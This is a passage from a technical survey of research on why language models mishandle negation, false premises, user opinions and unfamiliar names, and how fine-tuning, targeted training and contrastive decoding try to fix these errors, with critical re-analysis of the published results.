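Early matched tests of negation found that larger models did worse on negated prompts. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) used 300 items from each of nine datasets, asking once for the correct answer or an appropriate ending and once for an incorrect or inappropriate one. Across GPT-3 and OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size on the original prompts and fell on the negated ones. The average of the two stayed near 50%, as expected if the models treated both prompts as the same.

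In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of model size on accuracy depends on the model family and the prompt. They built 1,718 two-choice questions containing negation and tested four model families on a sample of 100. With a plain prompt, larger models were less accurate in three of the four families. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, accuracy rose with size in all four. For some combinations of family and prompt, accuracy fell and then recovered as size increased.

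Zhang and colleagues explain these patterns by separating knowledge of the answer from understanding of the negation. Suppose a model can answer a share $q$ of the ordinary questions, and takes the negation into account in a share $u$ of cases. If the two are independent, then with two choices

$$\text{accuracy on negated questions} = uq + (1-u)(1-q)$$

If a model always ignores the negation ($u = 0$), its accuracy drops from 40% to 10% as its knowledge rises from 60% to 90%, because it gets better at picking the answer that the negation has made wrong. More knowledge helps only when the model takes the negation into account more than half the time ($u > 1/2$). In the experiments, knowledge improved steadily with model size, while understanding of negation stayed low and then jumped, so accuracy fell and then rose in a U-shape.

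A more recent benchmark, from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring $u$ on its own. It contains 105,048 examples, made by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into existing questions. For the questions a model originally answered correctly, it counts how often the negated version changes the answer. A model that knows Madrid is the capital of Spain fails if it also answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" In the Gemma 3 family, the 4B model changed its answer in 39.1% of cases, the 12B in 47.4% and the 27B in 62.6%.

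Larger Gemma models make this error less often, but the 27B still makes it in more than a third of cases. The improvement is also uneven. On one set of logic questions, the rate went from 66.4% to 50.4% and then 70.1% as model size increased, and on another it hardly changed between the 12B and the 27B. Part of the difference between sizes may come from the larger models answering more of the original questions correctly, and so being tested on a different set of negated ones. Among recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. Some of the questions are odd enough that a person might take the "not" for a typo, which could make these rates higher than they would be for natural uses of negation.

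Two other papers confirm that the weakness persists but do not show how it varies with model size. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Llama-3.1 was right on 95.5% of positive prompts and 54.6% of negative ones, and the other five models also had a clear gap. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can still detect hallucinations after the text is rewritten in negated form. On one dataset, Qwen3-4B's F1 score, which penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms, fell from 82.8 to 28.2. The four models in this paper all have 4 to 8 billion parameters.

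### Whether a remedy works in larger models

A fall in errors with size means that larger models need a remedy less often, but it doesn't show whether the remedy works in them. The main results for the training remedy of Yoon and colleagues come from Gemma 3 12B, where it raised the rate of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on questions like those used in training. The 27B model did better without the remedy, but that isn't evidence that it would benefit in the same way. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned three OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on negated prompts, and each gain came with a matching loss on the original prompts. The best evidence that a remedy keeps working as models grow comes from the prompt with worked examples in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, though it dates from the GPT-3 era.

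How much a model needs a remedy for task framing has no clear relationship to its size. GPT-5.1 accepted false claims more readily than the 8B and 9B models, while Qwen3.5-Plus accepted them less readily. Chen and colleagues tested their remedies only on the two small models and had to refit them for each. The best strength for CDS was 10 in Qwen and 3 in Llama, and the best strength for DPA was 70 in Qwen and 9 in Llama.

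### Which cues have matched evidence

The evidence of a causal effect is strongest for task framing and negation. For each, several recent models gave false answers to requests whose underlying facts they had just handled correctly. Certainty phrases with no claim attached changed accuracy in older OpenAI models. These experiments do not establish whether a confident false claim causes more factual errors than a tentative one, because *SWAY* used questions without correct answers and *SemVerBench* used only tentative hints.

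None of these studies pairs a false premise with a true one, so they can't isolate the effect of the premise. The high correction rates for bare premises suggest that this effect is small in recent models unless something else in the prompt discourages correction. This section has no matched comparisons for exceptions, numbers or unfamiliar names.

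## Fine-tuning experiments aimed at a cue

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. Researchers supply a response for each example, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that response a higher probability. The fine-tuned model needs no extra computation when it runs. But it learns whatever rule fits the examples most easily, which can be cruder than the one the researchers intended.

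### Building the training data

For false premises, a careful version of the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a fact and check that the model knows it, by asking several times without the cue. "Which year's Nobel Prize in Physics did Einstein win?" passes if the answer is always 1921.
2. Write a question that contains the cue: "Why did Einstein receive the 1920 prize?"
3. Write a partner that differs only in the cue: "Why did Einstein receive the 1921 prize?"
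4. Supply the correct response to each. The first needs a correction ("His was the 1921 prize, which he won for the photoelectric effect") and the second a plain answer ("For the photoelectric effect").
5. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of facts and train on all the pairs.
6. Test on new facts, to rule out memorisation, and on new phrasings, such as a request to summarise Einstein's 1920 acceptance speech. A model that has only learned to distrust questions beginning "Why did" will fail the second test.

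If the model doesn't know which year's prize Einstein won, it can't tell the two questions apart, and training it to dispute one and accept the other teaches it to guess. Other cues need small changes to the method. For task framing, each item needs four versions, with a true claim and a false claim each appearing with and without the frame. Otherwise the model might learn to object to every request for a museum label, even when the claim is true.

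### Why false premises alone lead to over-correction

If the training set leaves out the 1921 question and all others like it, every response in the set begins with an objection. Let $d_F$ be the probability that the model objects to the false version of a question and $d_T$ the probability that it objects to the true one. If we ignore the rest of the response, training minimises $-\log d_F$. The two versions differ by a single digit, so almost any change to the weights that raises $d_F$ will also raise $d_T$, and no example in the data lowers $d_T$ again.

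With both versions in the set, the loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log d_F - \log(1 - d_T)$$

A model that objects to everything now has a very high loss, because the second term grows without limit as $d_T$ approaches 1. A model that can't tell the versions apart has $d_F = d_T$, and its lowest possible loss is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, which it reaches by objecting half the time. To get below that, a model must use the difference between the questions, for instance by comparing the year in the prompt with the year it has stored.

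Some models object to nearly everything even without such training. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to sort questions with false premises from questions with true ones, without showing it any examples. It caught 98.5% of the false premises, but its overall accuracy was 53.2% on a test with equal numbers of both, so it correctly classified only 8% of the questions with true premises.

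Training on negation can also hurt performance elsewhere. When Jang and colleagues trained OPT models on negated prompts, losses on ordinary prompts offset the gains on negated ones. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to a 96.6% rate of changed answers, but a model that always switched its answer would score 100%, so this result should be read alongside accuracy on the original questions.

### Training on false-premise questions

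Hu and colleagues built their training set, FalseQA, from matched pairs. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, such as a request to list software developed by Edison. They then changed each one as little as possible to make the premise true, in this case by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. Some edits were larger. In one pair, the questions were where the tennis match was "launched" in the 1200s and where the French Open was held in 2021. A model could tell these apart by style alone.

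The researchers trained models on up to 1,187 pairs and tested them on 687 others. Each model had to begin its output with a label, "tricky question" or "true question", and then give an explanation or an answer. The main models were MACAW-11B, a question-answering model, and Meta's OPT-2.7B. To measure over-correction, the researchers also used ordinary science questions from the ARC-DA dataset. In some runs they mixed a few of these questions into the training data, a technique called data replay.

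The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives an F1 score for how well the answers match the reference answers. The third column follows from the published accuracy and the second column because the test contains equal numbers of true and false premises.

| Training | False premises flagged | True partners flagged | Science questions flagged | Science answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
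| MACAW-11B, none | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs and replay | 72.1 | 16.3 | 1.8 | 30.4 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 32.3 |
| 1,187 pairs and replay | 85.6 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 49.1 |
| OPT-2.7B, none | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 39.0 |
| 1,187 pairs | 75.9 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| 1,187 pairs and replay | 76.8 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 35.3 |

Training made both models far better at catching false premises. Although half of the training questions had true premises, OPT then flagged a third of the science questions as tricky. Matched pairs prevent a model from disputing everything, but it may still dispute questions written in another style.

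Replay appears to solve only part of this problem. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 1.4% figure in their introduction, but the third column shows that MACAW still flagged 12.2% of the true partners with replay, against 14.6% without it, and OPT flagged slightly more than before. The replayed questions came from the same set as the science questions in the test, so the models may just have learned that questions in the ARC-DA style are never tricky. Testing them on ordinary questions from a third source would settle whether this is the explanation. Replay also failed to restore MACAW's science answers fully.

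Larger models separated true from false premises more accurately in all three families. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 73.7% between OPT-350M and OPT-2.7B, from 75.4% to 84.0% between T5-Large and T5-11B, and from 76.7% to 86.6% between the smallest and largest MACAW. The researchers suggest that larger models store more knowledge and need less training to apply it.

The researchers describe the training as activating knowledge that the models already have. In a preliminary check, they asked five models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and all five compared the eggs. According to the paper, all five answered correctly when asked directly about the premise, but in the table of responses, the untrained MACAW answers "Yes" to "Do tigers lay eggs?" After training, it replied that tigers don't lay eggs. This improvement therefore doesn't clearly show that training stopped a model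 from hallucinating about something it already knew. The researchers didn't filter FalseQA by what each model knew, so we can't tell how many of the other improvements were of that kind.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT already handled false-premise questions satisfactorily, and recent models have more trouble with a false premise inside a routine task. FalseQA contains no such tasks. Hu and colleagues also tested no cue other than the false premise, and the only general ability they tested was answering science questions.

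### Training against agreement with the user

A user's stated opinion can act as a cue even when the question itself takes nothing for granted. To weaken it, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated examples in which the opinion carries no information about the truth. (Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to go along with its user.) They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into claims and added an invented professor who agrees or disagrees at random. A review that reads "this movie is great" leads to four kinds of example:

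| Claim about the review | Professor's opinion | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| It is positive | Agrees | Agree |
| It is positive | Disagrees | Agree |
| It is not positive | Agrees | Disagree |
| It is not positive | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model that always copies the professor, or always contradicts him, gives the right response in only two of the four rows, so the design guards against both habits.

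Wei and colleagues also removed every claim that the model judged wrongly when they left out the professor. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM came close to perfect accuracy on the main test after training with this filter, but behaved erratically after training without it.

For a weak model, however, a single two-choice question is a poor test of knowledge. If a model knows a share $k$ of the claims and guesses the rest, it also passes half of the claims it doesn't know, and lucky guesses make up

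$$\frac{(1-k)/2}{k + (1-k)/2} = \frac{1-k}{1+k}$$

of the examples that remain. That is about 5% when the model knows 90% of the claims, but 67% when it knows only 20%. Asking each question six times, as Simhi and colleagues did, would remove nearly all of them.

The researchers trained four Flan-PaLM models, with 8 billion, 62 billion (in two versions) and 540 billion parameters, on five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data. They then tested the models on 2,500 false sums. A typical prompt introduces a professor of mathematics who agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446 and asks whether the model agrees too. Before the training, all four models tended to agree with the professor, although the three larger ones rejected nearly all of the sums when no one had endorsed them. After the training, the larger models rejected nearly all of the sums whether or not someone had endorsed them. The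 training data contained no arithmetic, so the effect had carried over to a new subject.

By contrast, the 8B model agreed with every false sum, with or without the filter. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to judge the claims and had passed the filter by guessing, as the formula above would predict.

This test has a serious gap because every sum is false, so a model that always answers "Disagree" scores 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums but found in preliminary experiments that the models, especially small ones, couldn't reliably recognise them even without a professor in the prompt. The high scores on false sums before training may therefore partly reflect a general preference for "Disagree". Blanket disagreement is unlikely to explain the later results, because the training data were mixed, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

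The models also became less likely to repeat the user's view on questions about politics and philosophy and on survey questions about language research. These reductions were modest, ranging from 4.7% in one of the 62B models to 10.0% in the other. All the training and test prompts used the same dialogue format, and the researchers tested only one cue, the user's opinion. They report no loss on MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

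### Training a few attention heads

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, including those unrelated to the cue. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to limit these changes by locating the attention heads that make a model back down and training only those. Their cue is a user's objection to the model's answer: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In response, Meta's Llama-2-13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

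To locate the heads, the researchers used a matched pair of prompts, one in which the user says "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" and one with "I do think". They ran the model on both, then ran it again on the first prompt with the output of a single head replaced by its output from the second. This procedure is called path patching. If the model becomes less inclined to begin with "Apologies" and more inclined to begin with "Yes", the head was helping to transmit the objection. The measure of inclination was

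$$F = \frac{y_{\text{Apologies}}}{y_{\text{Apologies}} + y_{\text{Yes}}}$$

where $y$ is the logit of each word, and a head's score is the relative change in $F$. This is an odd choice if the logits are raw scores. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet it changes $F$. With logits of 20 and 18, $F$ is 0.53, and with logits of 10 and 8, which imply the same odds, it is 0.56.

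A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers disabled the selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages from the "I do think" prompts. About 4% of the heads had a notable influence, and as more of these were disabled, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%. A small part of the model therefore causes much of the effect, at least for this wording.

The researchers then trained only the matrices belonging to those heads. They left the feed-forward layers alone because these are usually thought to store facts. In tests on Mistral and Llama-2 models, this reduced backing down at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. In further tests of reasoning, arithmetic and code generation, ordinary fine-tuning damaged general ability, while training only the selected heads caused little loss.

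Both rates given above for Llama-2-13B measure how often the model fails to defend a right answer, so a model that replied "Yes, I'm sure" to every objection would score zero on both. A fair test must also include users who object to wrong answers, which are this cue's equivalent of true premises, and measure how often the model corrects itself. The benchmark takes questions from five datasets but follows each with the same objection, so success on all five is evidence that the fine-tuning works on new questions, but not that it works on new phrasings of the objection or on other cues.

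### Training a model to decline what it doesn't know

Models need a different kind of training for unfamiliar names, because the right response is often to admit ignorance. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning) for this purpose. It trains the effect of a steering vector into the weights, so that no one has to add the vector each time the model runs.

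The method begins by asking the model each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. The researchers then compute a steering vector $v$ from the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups. For a question $x$ with activation $a(x)$, the target is

$$t(x) = a(x) \pm \alpha v$$

with a plus sign for unknown questions, which moves them towards refusal, and a minus sign for known ones. Finally, they train part of a single layer until its output $\hat a(x)$ is close to the target, by minimising the average of $\lVert t(x) - \hat a(x) \rVert^2$. In Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 16 and a strength $\alpha$ of 4. No other layer has to run during this training. In their experiments, 640 examples worked as well as 12,800 did for the standard methods.

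The next table shows results, in percent, for CASAL and ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. Both test sets are separate from the training data. For TriviaQA, the researchers trained on questions based on Wikipedia and tested on questions based on other web pages.

| | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | CASAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA: unknown questions not refused | 74.4 | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| PopQA: known questions refused | 18.2 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
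| PopQA: accuracy on known questions | 91.1 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| TriviaQA: unknown questions not refused | 50.7 | 35.4 | 32.4 |
| TriviaQA: known questions refused | 7.9 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| TriviaQA: accuracy on known questions | 95.8 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

CASAL's main advantage over two common alternatives, preference training by DPO and reinforcement learning by GRPO, is that it takes fewer resources. Models trained with DPO and GRPO failed to refuse 24.9% and 24.2% of the unknown PopQA questions, almost the same as with CASAL.

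The training also lowered accuracy on known questions by 6 to 7 points in both sets. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.1%. In their discussion, the researchers give the figure after training as 92.0%, but that number comes from the training data.

An answer to an unknown question counted as a hallucination if it contained no phrase such as "do not have" or "cannot confirm", even if it happened to be right. Any answer with such a phrase passed. One sample output from the trained model contains a disclaimer that it has no information on Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, followed by a suggestion of another man, with dates of birth and death. The check would pass this answer whether or not the man existed. The results on known questions have a related problem. Before training, the refusal rate and accuracy on PopQA add up to 109%, so either some answers contained both a refusal phrase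 and the right fact or the accuracy figure leaves out refusals.

After training on TriviaQA, the share of unknown questions that the model answered without refusing reportedly fell from 50.7% to 11.7% on a different dataset, EntityQA. This is the most striking result, but the researchers probably copied the starting values from TriviaQA by mistake. The starting figure matches the one for TriviaQA to the second decimal place, as does the starting accuracy of 95.82%, although another table in the paper gives EntityQA an accuracy of 88.59%. The 11.7% may well be right, but the size of the improvement is unknown, so the result should be set aside for now.

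Training barely changed Llama's general ability. Its score on MMLU stayed at 68.0%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.5% to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues also obtained large reductions in a 7B model that answers questions about images and in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token. They tested each of these different designs at only one size, so the results can't show whether a larger model of the same design would also benefit.

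CASAL targets missing knowledge, usually about a person, song, film or place, rather than misleading phrases. Yang and colleagues did not test it on false premises, negations or confident claims. The method could even make the model worse at catching false premises. Einstein is a familiar name, and if the model's activations for "Why did Einstein receive the 1920 prize?" resemble those for known questions, the training will push it towards answering. Testing pairs of true and false premises about well-known people would show whether this happens.

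### Removing similar texts from the training data

The remedies described above add examples or change how a model learns from them, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) deleted examples in *KSHSeek*. They argue that models make some errors because texts on different subjects share words. Their motivating example is the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, which several commercial assistants got wrong. In a list of software versions, 9.11 comes after 9.9, and a model may apply that order to ordinary numbers.

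Their experiments concern overlap between datasets rather than this question. They combined four sets of questions, on science, finance, sport and general knowledge, in which each question comes with a passage that normally contains the answer. A program compared texts across the sets using two measures. One was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. For the science test, the program then deleted 189 of about 47,000 examples, all from the other three subjects, because they had the highest similarity or appeared most often among the closest matches.

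Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 124, 350 and 774 million parameters with and without the deleted examples, and fine-tuned TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. After fine-tuning, the 774M model produced 6.5% fewer of what they call knowledge-shortcut hallucinations. TinyLlama also produced fewer, but the 124M model benefited little. They conclude that the method suits larger models better.

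That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The next table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the fine-tuned models' answers and the correct answers on the science test, in the original experiment and a repeat.

| Model | Original: all data | Original: pruned | Repeat: all data | Repeat: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.504 |
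| GPT-2, 774M | 0.622 | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.620 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.386 | 0.393 | not given | not given |

Pruning helped the 774M model both times, but by less than the difference between its two runs on the full data. For the two smaller models, pruning had no effect or helped slightly in the original experiment, but hurt in the repeat. In the 350M row, five of the six published values for the repeat on all data are identical to those for the original experiment on pruned data, so the same run may appear under both labels. The researchers also did not compare pruning with deleting 189 examples at random, which would show how much of any change comes from the choice of texts.

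The hallucination count includes any answer that is unstable when the model tries again, contains a word absent from the passage and question, and shares such a word with the group of highly similar texts. The procedure never compares the answer with the correct one. Pruning also removes texts from the group used to define a hallucination, so if the researchers recomputed the group after pruning, the count could fall even if the model's answers stayed the same.

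Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a second set of questions, unrelated to the science set, and found only small changes in either direction. They did not use matched pairs, true and false premises, or other cues.

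## Experiments that change how the next word is chosen

The remedies in this section all use contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of predictions before choosing each token. They therefore affect the answer from its first token.

### The contrastive score

Most of these methods fit one formula, which Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses to compare them:

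$$s(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w)$$

$w$ is a candidate for the next token, and $p_+(w)$ is its probability in the preferred prediction. The reference prediction, $p_-$, should contain more of the error. The positive weights $a$ and $b$ set how much each prediction counts. A token's score rises if its probability is much higher in the preferred prediction than in the reference. The program picks the token with the highest score, $s(w)$, or samples in proportion to $e^{s(w)}$. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced the approach, with both weights set to 1, $p_+$ taken from a large model and $p_-$ from a small one.

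The subtraction can give a high score to a token that is unlikely under both predictions, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number and subtracting it adds a large bonus. The usual safeguard is to consider only tokens whose probability under $p_+$ is at least some fraction, often a tenth, of the top token's.

The Einstein question illustrates how the score works and the assumption behind it. Suppose the model is about to state the year of his prize. The probabilities below are invented. "Masked" means that a blank replaces the year in the question. The last two rows give $e^{s(w)}$ for weights of 2 and 1.

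| | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the false premise | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability with the premise masked | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 log p(with) − log p(without) | 0.60² / 0.10 = 3.60 | 0.30² / 0.70 = 0.13 |
| 2 log p(without) − log p(with) | 0.10² / 0.60 = 0.02 | 0.70² / 0.30 = 1.63 |

If 1920 and 1921 were the only two candidates, the first contrast would raise the probability of 1920, the false year, from 67% to 97%, while the second would give 1921 a probability of 99%. The two contrasts use the same numbers with opposite signs, so choosing the sign means deciding in advance whether to trust the prompt or the model's memory.

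The safeguard matters here too. Suppose 1879, the year of Einstein's birth, has a probability of 0.001 with the premise masked and 0.0000001 with it present. Its value in the last row would be 10, which is higher than the value for 1921. A limit of a tenth of the top probability sets the cutoff at 0.07, which excludes 1879.

A sign that corrects answers to questions with false premises can also spoil answers to questions with true ones. If the user's question correctly gives the year as 1921, the model might give 1921 a probability of 0.95 and 1920 a probability of 0.01. The masked question is the same as before, so its probabilities are still 0.70 and 0.10. The second contrast now gives 0.70² / 0.95 = 0.52 for 1921 and 0.10² / 0.01 = 1.00 for 1920, so the program picks the wrong year. It penalises whatever year the user mentioned, true or false. Answering the masked question alone would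 have given 1921 both times, but that only works if someone already knows which word to mask.

An alternative is to vary the weights with the model's confidence. Huang describes a method, Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, that mixes the logits from three prompts: one without the context, one with it, and one that tells the model to decline. The method sets the weights for each question, so the model can answer from memory, answer from the context, or say that it can't answer. But Huang points out that the model's confidence doesn't show that a source is true.

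### With and without the context

Context-aware decoding takes the side of the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model once with a context $c$ and a query $x$, and once with the query alone, then choose the next token $y$ from

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. The input to both runs also includes the answer so far. Setting $\alpha = 1$, the value the researchers used when context and memory disagree, gives the contrast that strengthened 1920.

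It suits the tasks they chose. In MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, for example by writing a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". The start of the saying cues the memorised ending, "never", and removing the instruction shows how strong that cue is. NQ-Swap pairs a question with a passage in which another name replaces the right answer, and the model scores only if it gives the replacement. Natural Questions (NQ) supplies the original passages. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

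| Model | MemoTrap: usual | MemoTrap: contrast | NQ-Swap: usual | NQ-Swap: contrast | NQ: usual | NQ: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 | 41.0 | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 23.8 | 57.1 | 11.7 | 36.7 | 22.3 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 | 50.6 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B did much worse on altered passages than on unaltered ones under the usual rule, but slightly better on the altered ones under the contrast. This is good evidence that the contrast reduced the model's reliance on memory. The ten-point gain on unaltered passages needs another explanation, since those passages agree with the truth. The model may have relied more on the passage, or given its answers in a form that matched the reference. FLAN-T5, already trained to follow instructions, gained far less and lost three points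 on the unaltered passages.

A model succeeds on NQ-Swap by repeating a false statement from a passage, which is right only if the user wants to know what is in the document rather than what is true. Huang makes the same point about a passage with a wrong date. Removing the passage may lower that date's probability more than any other token's, so contrasting the predictions with and without the passage makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less true. A false premise in a question creates the same problem on a smaller scale, and context-aware decoding with its usual sign should make the problem worse, although Shi and colleagues did not test false-premise questions.

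They also report that the benefit on the two conflict tests grows with model size, based on OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But in their main results, which cover two model sizes from each of four families on both tests, the larger model gained more in only four of the eight comparisons.

### Restoring a condition the model ignores

Models sometimes neglect a true and important part of the prompt. When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian born in France. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to competition between phrases. "Machine learning" occurs with Bengio's name so often in training text that it outweighs the rarer condition "African". In one of the paper's examples, the neglected word is a negation. When asked who was not a physicist known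 for relativity, the open model OLMo answered Einstein.

To study the effect in a controlled setting, the team trained models on sets of statements that share most of their words. In one set, five questions about where an event took place have the answer Dubai and a sixth has the answer Istanbul. The model hallucinates if it answers "Dubai" to the sixth. The researchers divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model correctly recalls the common answer. They found that this ratio rises linearly with the logarithm of each of the following: the frequency of the common statements relative to the rarer ones, the length of the shared wording relative to the distinctive part, and the size of the model.

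The rate can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. In the group's earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% when the common statements outnumbered the rare ones by 100 to 1. The evidence that the rate rises with model size is also weaker than the word "law" suggests. Within the Pythia family, the average rate was between 77% and 79% for models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 82% at 2.8 billion. Higher rates, around 90%, came from other families, which differ in more than size. The researchers also didn't check separately that a model had learned the rare answer, so some of these errors may reflect missing knowledge.

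Their remedy, CoDA, looks for the neglected words and then strengthens them. A program masks one token of the prompt at a time and compares the predictions before and after. If masking "African" barely changes the answer, the model was probably ignoring it. For tokens that are plausible in both predictions, the program then uses

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ the masked one. Names that fit machine learning in general lose their advantage, and names that fit African researchers gain. A separate rule rewards tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt. (The paper's account of the detector is inconsistent: a positive total should mean that these extra tokens outweigh the neglect, but the text takes it as a sign of neglect.)

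The next table shows the percentage of exact matches. The overshadowing tests are the team's own, and the figures for DoLa (a method explained below) come from the same experiment.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-chat: usual | DoLa | CoDA | Mistral-7B: usual | DoLa | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 27.7 |
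| Overshadowing, time of an event | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, artificial text | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

The abstract's gains of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% are percentage points. The first is for Mistral and the other two are for Llama. CoDA did better than asking the model to reason step by step wherever the team tried both. On general tests with Llama-2-7B, CoDA slightly lowered scores on MMLU (from 42.7% to 41.2%) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense (from 75.6% to 73.8%), but slightly raised the score on Natural Questions (from 22.1% to 24.3%).

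The 2024 paper compares a similar contrast with cheaper remedies on questions about celebrities. Figures are error rates in percent.

| Model | No remedy | Repeat the rare condition | Added instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 65.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.7 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 79.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 76.4 |

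The contrast worked best in all three models, but even the best-performing model still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. It helped the 13B Llama less than the 7B, with a gain of 9.7 points compared with 13.7. The prompt remedies helped little in the 7B models and somewhat more in the 13B.

Negation would be an obvious use for CoDA, since "not" is a short word that models often ignore. In the 2024 paper, Llama-2-7B trained on unbalanced sets gave the un-negated answer to between 73% and 83% of negated questions, relative to its recall of the common ones. But neither paper reports results for CoDA on negation. With a false premise, the method again pushes the model toward the wrong answer. If the masked word is "1920", the score favours 1920 by 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 to 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. CoDA rests on the assumption that a neglected word should get more weight, which holds for "not" and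 "African" but not for a mistaken year.

### Late and early layers

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) compares a model's early and final predictions within one computation, so it doesn't require removing anything from the prompt. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) apply the model's final matrix to the output of earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In their example, the correct answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout, but "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later layers. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one therefore favours "Olympia".

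For each token, the program picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and scores the candidates by

$$s(w) = \log q_N(w) - \log q_M(w)$$

where $q_N$ is the final prediction and $q_M$ the earlier one. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top probability compete. The choice of layer matters, since a random earlier layer gave worse results than no contrast at all. The researchers also used validation questions to decide which range of layers to search. The later part worked best for the short answers of TruthfulQA and the earlier part for long passages and reasoning.

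The original results on TruthfulQA are now mainly of historical interest, but they contain a useful lesson about scoring. For LLaMA-33B, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, while the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Both can happen because the test counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and the prompt offered the model that reply. Subtracting the published figures gives the full picture, in percent:

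| LLaMA-33B | Usual decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| True but uninformative | 30.8 | 7.3 |
| False | 37.5 | 43.6 |

DoLa made the model answer more often. "I have no comment" fell from 38.1% of replies to 8.2%, while useful true answers rose by 17.4 percentage points and false answers by 6.1. Hallucination therefore increased by the definition used here, though a reader who wants answers will consider the change an improvement. The model's informative answers were also more reliable, with the share that were true rising from 46% to 53%, although the two figures cover different sets of questions.

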